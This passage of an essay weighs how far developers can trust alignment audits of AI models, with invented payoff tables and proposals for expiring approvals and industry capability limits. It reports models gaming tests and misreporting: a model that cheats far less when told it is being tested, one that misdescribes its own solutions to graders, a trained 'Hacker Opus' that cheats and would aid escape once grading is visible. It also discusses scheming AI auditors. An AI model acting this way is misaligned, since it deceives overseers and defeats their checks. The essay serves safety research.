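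Pachocki has proposed limiting the progress of models until developers can supervise them more reliably, according to Exame. Developers could tie such a limit to tests of how readable a model's reasoning is, not only to its abilities. An OpenAI finding suggests these tests would be hard to cheat for now. When testers asked Astra to make its misbehaviour more visible in its reasoning than usual, it couldn't, so it probably couldn't inflate its readability score to avoid the limit. A later model might be able to, so developers would have to repeat the experiment with each new one.

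## What should be done before the reliability question is settled?

Safeguards and capability limits reduce how much depends on alignment audits, but developers still have to decide now how far to trust a passing result, even though nobody has measured how often audits miss faults that arise naturally. One way to decide is to estimate how good or bad each option would be if audits are reliable and if they are not, and then ask how much effort learning more would be worth.

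### Choosing without knowing

Suppose a developer can either rely on audits, using every model that passes, or practise restraint, holding back its most capable models and restricting the rest. The payoffs here are invented:

| Strategy | If audits are reliable | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on audits | 100 | −300 |
| Restraint | 40 | 20 |

If p is the probability that audits are reliable, relying on them is worth 400p − 300 on average, and restraint is worth 20p + 20. Relying on them is better only if p is above 84%.

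If there is a 60% chance that audits are reliable, relying on them would lose 60 points on average and restraint would gain 32. A developer that could learn whether audits are reliable before choosing would average 68 points (60% × 100 + 40% × 20). Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 36 points (68 − 32), which is the most any study could be worth.

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose a study endorses reliable audits 90% of the time but endorses unreliable ones 30% of the time. An endorsement would raise p from 60% to 82%, which is still too low. The developer would choose restraint whatever the study found, so the study is worth nothing. If it endorsed unreliable audits only 10% of the time, an endorsement would raise p to 93%, and the study would be worth about 20 points.

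Even if the original study had endorsed every reliable audit, an endorsement would have raised p only to 83%, still too low to justify trusting the audits. A much stricter study, which endorsed half of reliable audits and 5% of unreliable ones, would be worth about 12 points. Avoiding false reassurance matters most here because trusting an unreliable audit scores 320 points worse than restraint, while distrusting a reliable one loses only 60.

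The 30% study could still help a developer that already trusted audits. If the developer started with p at 90%, it would rely on audits by default, but a bad result would lower p to 56% and lead it to stop. The study is worth 17 points to this developer. A cheap, fallible test can therefore be useful to a developer that is confident in audits, even when a good result wouldn't persuade a cautious developer to rely on them.

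The answers also depend on the payoffs. This table keeps the starting probability at 60%:

| Change to the example | Probability of reliability needed | Value of the 30% study | Value of the 10% study |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0 | 20 |
| Safeguards cut the loss from 300 to 100 | 67% | 18 | 28 |
| The loss is 3,000 | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| Restraint pays only 10 and −100, because a careless rival takes the lead | 69% | 25 | 41 |

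If the loss is 3,000, a study is useful only if it endorses fewer than about 3% of unreliable audits. The last row represents the common objection that restraint achieves little if rivals race ahead. Under that assumption, relying on audits is more attractive, but still not the better choice for someone who thinks the audits are 60% likely to be reliable.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) addressed a similar choice by tying the company's strategy to how hard it turns out to be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely good enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic's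 job would then be to collect evidence of this and warn others.

Anthropic didn't know which scenario was true, so it chose a portfolio of research. Most of it was meant to help in the intermediate scenario, where the company thought its work would matter most, and some was meant to help find out which scenario was true. Anthropic also said it should act as if the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

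Anthropic explained why that evidence would be hard to get. If its methods produced models that behaved well even on very hard tests, this could mean that alignment was easy, or that the models had learned to appear aligned. A study that gives good results about equally often in both cases doesn't help distinguish them, however hard its tests are. Anthropic hoped that interpretability would, and called this a "big, risky bet". The bet has not clearly succeeded yet, since tools that read a model's internals did worse than the best conversational tools at finding the faults planted in AuditBench's models.

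*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core views* committed the company to act as if alignment might be very hard, and that it now behaves more like an ordinary competitor in the AI race. The commitment is difficult to enforce because Anthropic never said which actions it ruled out or how much evidence would release the company from it. Under *Core views*, Anthropic needed evidence before it could relax. Amodei's recent promise to stop if safe AI came to look impossible instead lets the company continue until there is evidence for stopping.

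### Reliable for which models, and which faults?

Audits might work for today's models and fail for the next ones. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a small experiment on two Anthropic models. The task tempted the models to cheat, and some prompts began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a test of their behaviour. Adding this sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate only from 57% to 53%, but reduced the rate for its successor, Fable 5.2, from 34% to 7%.

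The experiment covers one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But if they hold up, a test that was fairly informative about one model became misleading about the next. That would fit OpenAI's finding that each generation of models is better at recognising tests.

An audit's reliability can also depend on how long the model works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. The old tests may have been adequate for models that worked for shorter periods and so had fewer chances to go wrong.

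An audit can be reliable for one purpose and unreliable for another. Hsu and Arnesen found that a test gave inaccurate estimates of how often OpenAI's models heed warnings in real use, but OpenAI points out that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. A developer could reasonably use such a test to choose between two models, but not to estimate how often either would misbehave.

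Similarly, an audit may be good at finding careless faults, such as deleting files without asking, but poor at finding ones the model conceals. A pass would support using the model where concealed faults could do little harm, for example to draft documents that a person will read, but it would be a poor reason to let the model manage a company's security systems.

A developer that treats reliability as a single yes-or-no question will give up some of these benefits. Suppose it is 90% sure that audits work for its current models but only 50% sure that they will for the next generation, and the original payoffs apply to each generation. Relying on audits for both would lose 40 points on average, and restraint for both would gain 68. Relying on audits for the current models and using restraint for the next generation would gain 90.

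### Trust that expires

If each new generation of models might defeat the auditors, developers should trust an audit only for a limited time. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that its audit works today, and each new generation has a one in ten chance of making the audit unreliable. The developer's confidence falls to about 86% after one generation and 77% after two. With the original payoffs, it could rely on the audit for one more generation before having to revalidate it. If the chance were one in five, its confidence would fall to 76% after just one generation.

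A developer or regulator could write such a limit into each approval. The approval would name the model, the permitted uses, and the kinds of fault the auditors had shown they could find. It might last six months, but end sooner if the developer trained the model further, gave it important new permissions, or found that it behaved differently when told it was being tested. When the approval expired, the model would lose any permissions that depended on the audit. Before the approval could be renewed, auditors would have to find faults that someone else had planted in models of the new generation.

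An approval that expires differs from an if-then commitment because nobody has to find a problem for restraint to begin. If auditors run out of time or can't agree, the approval ends. That makes it harder for a developer to benefit from ambiguity, but it also gives the developer a strong reason to press for renewal, which would be a formality if nobody ever refused it.

Pachocki's proposed limits on AI progress would work in a similar way across the industry. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects current auditing methods to get worse as models become more aware of being tested. He wants developers to agree on a capability limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, then set further limits. They might, for instance, have to develop a successor to monitors that read a model's chain of thought. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry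 AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Altman supports the idea.

The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. On OpenAI's main evaluation set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.91 for GPT-4, and the company says it has seen transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Such a limit would apply before anyone had identified a particular danger. The milestone is the difficult part, because developers would need to agree on a test of whether they could really monitor their models.

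Renewal tests should also get harder as models improve. For dangerous capabilities, Karnofsky has suggested pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle. It would be a backstop and a goal for designing tests that are easier to run. Auditors could do the same by occasionally spending months on one model with full access, then checking how many of their findings a routine audit would have missed.

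### Steps that help in either case

One step worth taking whether or not audits turn out to be reliable is to build better models for testing auditors. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that being able to check alignment methods is arguably more important at present than the methods themselves, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a promising example. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, including flawed or impossible tasks, which encouraged cheating. The resulting model, called Hacker Opus, cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It would do both, however, if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the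 grader clearly visible.

The fault in Hacker Opus came from bad training environments, which a developer might use by accident, so it is probably more realistic than one planted with invented documents. An audit could miss this fault if it followed the usual advice to make tests look like real use and removed every sign of grading, so auditors should run some scenarios both with and without those signs.

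Developers should also keep old models, their training data and the records of past audits. When researchers invent a new auditing method, they can try it on models that passed earlier audits. If it found serious faults in 3 of 20 such models, the earlier audits would have wrongly passed at least 15% of that group. This would be rare evidence about faults that arose naturally, though it wouldn't give the full miss rate. Storing old models costs money and gives thieves more to steal, so developers need to protect them well.

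Outside access is also useful whether or not audits are reliable, because outsiders can confirm that a good audit works or expose a bad one. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic said at the time that much of the research on alignment tests stayed inside companies or came out late, and that this could create blind spots.

Outsiders can also check claims about restraint. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its delayed training run or will see when it starts. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's plans could confirm both. But Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that letting others verify what a company does is not the same as slowing down.

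A developer needs to prepare before it can slow down. It can keep older models in service so that customers don't depend on the next release, and write contracts that allow for delays. It can also warn investors, because shareholders who buy after a warning have less reason to complain about a delay. Tech Trenches reports that before Anthropic sold shares to the public, its prospectus said that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress compared with competitors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new advanced models, and that Amodei describes the delays as costly.

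### Steps that are hard to reverse

Until we know whether audits are reliable, the ability to change course is valuable, because a permanent choice can't make use of what we learn later. In the original example, suppose a year of restraint loses 10 points and ends with a perfect study of whether audits are reliable. Waiting for the result and then choosing would be worth 58 points on average, compared with 32 for permanent restraint and −60 for permanently relying on audits from the start.

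Publishing a model's weights is one of the hardest steps to reverse, because nobody can recall the copies. A developer that lets a model of uncertain alignment help train its successors may pass on a fault that is hard to trace later. If a hospital or power company rebuilds its work around one model, withdrawing that model may become too dangerous or expensive.

If a developer trains its models to pass every audit method it has, it has no independent way left to check them.

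Restraint can also close off options. If a company disbanded its audit teams during a long pause, or a treaty banned experiments on existing models, it would be harder to find out whether the pause was still necessary.

### Could investing in audits create false confidence?

An impressive audit programme may make people trust audits more than they should. Suppose audits are still 60% likely to be reliable, but managers see a large team and a thick report and come to believe the figure is 90%. They would switch from restraint to relying on audits, and the developer would lose 92 points on average. That is more than twice what it would have been worth to know for certain whether audits are reliable.

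For example, when peralice first ran a wider set of tests on Fable 5.2, the model hardly ever seemed to cheat. Automated graders had flagged a few cases, but the model's explanations made these look like grader errors. Closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. A hurried reader could have dismissed correct warnings and concluded that Anthropic had solved the problem.

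The danger may grow as AI systems take over more safety research. Implicit Assumptions' *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes could make people complacent and leave little margin if the methods suddenly failed. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen, and that companies could use the promise of automated safety research as cover for reckless development. He says that to counter complacency, developers need detailed plans for delegating responsibly. He also says people should judge whether an approach works separately from how others might misuse the idea, and find other ways to prevent the misuse.

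Those replies don't remove the 92-point loss, which comes from people being overconfident in an approach that may well work. A better defence of investing in audits is that developers often release models anyway, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra after inconclusive safety tests. In those cases, even a weak audit may find a problem the developer can fix.

The objection is strongest where a developer would not have released a model without the audit. In that case, whoever decides on the release should see the audit's result alongside its miss rate on planted faults and a list of the faults that nobody has tested for. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on real internal transcripts, but intends to keep parallel lines of argument. Keeping them is sensible as long as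 they don't depend on the same tests.

### Checking research done by AI

AI systems may soon do much of the work to improve audits, and someone will have to judge that work. Carlsmith distinguishes judging the work itself from judging the process that produced it. Most real judgements mix the two. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because an ordinary person would struggle to invent one. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, a convincing report from an AI auditor is good evidence only if the auditor either couldn't or wouldn't write an equally convincing false one.

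Carlsmith thinks research is easiest to judge when success means improving a number. He is also fairly hopeful about experiments. He worries most about conceptual research, such as arguments about how future models might behave, where people can do little except think and argue. Estimating an audit's reliability takes both experiments and conceptual research, since researchers need an argument that results on planted faults also apply to natural ones.

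Recent evidence supports his optimism about the easier end. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train away ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods reduced these problems significantly, and worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But public benchmarks already measured all ten problems, so the results are little evidence of whether AI agents can find a fault for which no benchmark exists.

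A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that this difference may be permanent, because progress in capabilities eventually shows up in things people can measure, such as revenue, while people have only their own fallible judgement to assess alignment. If the difference is permanent, AI may always speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

Carlsmith suggests measuring how fallible that judgement is, using questions with known answers. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then have physicists from other fields try to reach those results with the system's help. Researchers could also insert subtle mistakes into good work and see whether people catch them with AI assistance.

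The same method would work for audits. Researchers could give people two AI-written reports on a model with a planted fault, one correct and one that wrongly clears the model, and count how often people believe the wrong one. That count would estimate the rate of false reassurance, the figure that mattered most in the payoff example. The estimate would be too low if real AI auditors were scheming, because they might choose errors that people are especially bad at noticing. Carlsmith notes that scientists built their good record of judging each other's work mostly without facing much deliberate sabotage.

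### Which experiments could change a decision?

An experiment can change a decision only if some possible result would push confidence in the audit across the threshold for relying on it. Several affordable experiments could do this:

| Experiment | Result that could change the decision |
|---|---|
| Tell the model that it is being tested in half of the audit's scenarios | Its behaviour changes a lot, so the audit is a poor guide to ordinary use |
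| Have people who know the audit build faulty models to defeat it, and mix them with sound ones | The auditors miss many faulty models, or catch nearly all of them with few false alarms |
| Compare audit results with records of everyday use | The audit predicts real misbehaviour well, or only ranks models, or does neither |
| Try a new method on models that passed earlier audits | It finds serious faults that the earlier audits missed |

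Anthropic is well placed to run the first of these. Its tools for reading a model's internal workings suggested that in 43% of automated audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

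In the experiment, a model may not believe what testers tell it, and may suspect a test even when they say nothing, so finding no change in behaviour would be weaker evidence than finding a large change. The second experiment can also more easily show that an audit is unreliable than that it is reliable. A single faulty model that passes the audit might be enough to stop a high-stakes release, while showing that the audit is good enough could take hundreds of models.

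Other experiments, such as rerunning an auditor on the same planted faults or repeating a test that a scheming model would pass, are unlikely to change anything. Rising scores on safety benchmarks may also be weak evidence of better alignment. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks mostly track a model's general capabilities. Where they do, more capable models will score higher even if they are no better aligned.

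Giving a very capable model a real opportunity to seize power would settle the matter, but the experiment is too dangerous to run. Carlsmith replies that people often predict behaviour they haven't tested. For example, he can be confident that an acquaintance he is about to hand a butcher's knife won't stab him. But that confidence comes from seeing how the acquaintance, and people in general, behave when nobody is testing them. To have similar confidence in a model, developers would need long records of what it did when it had no reason to suspect a test, including when it could have gained from misbehaving.
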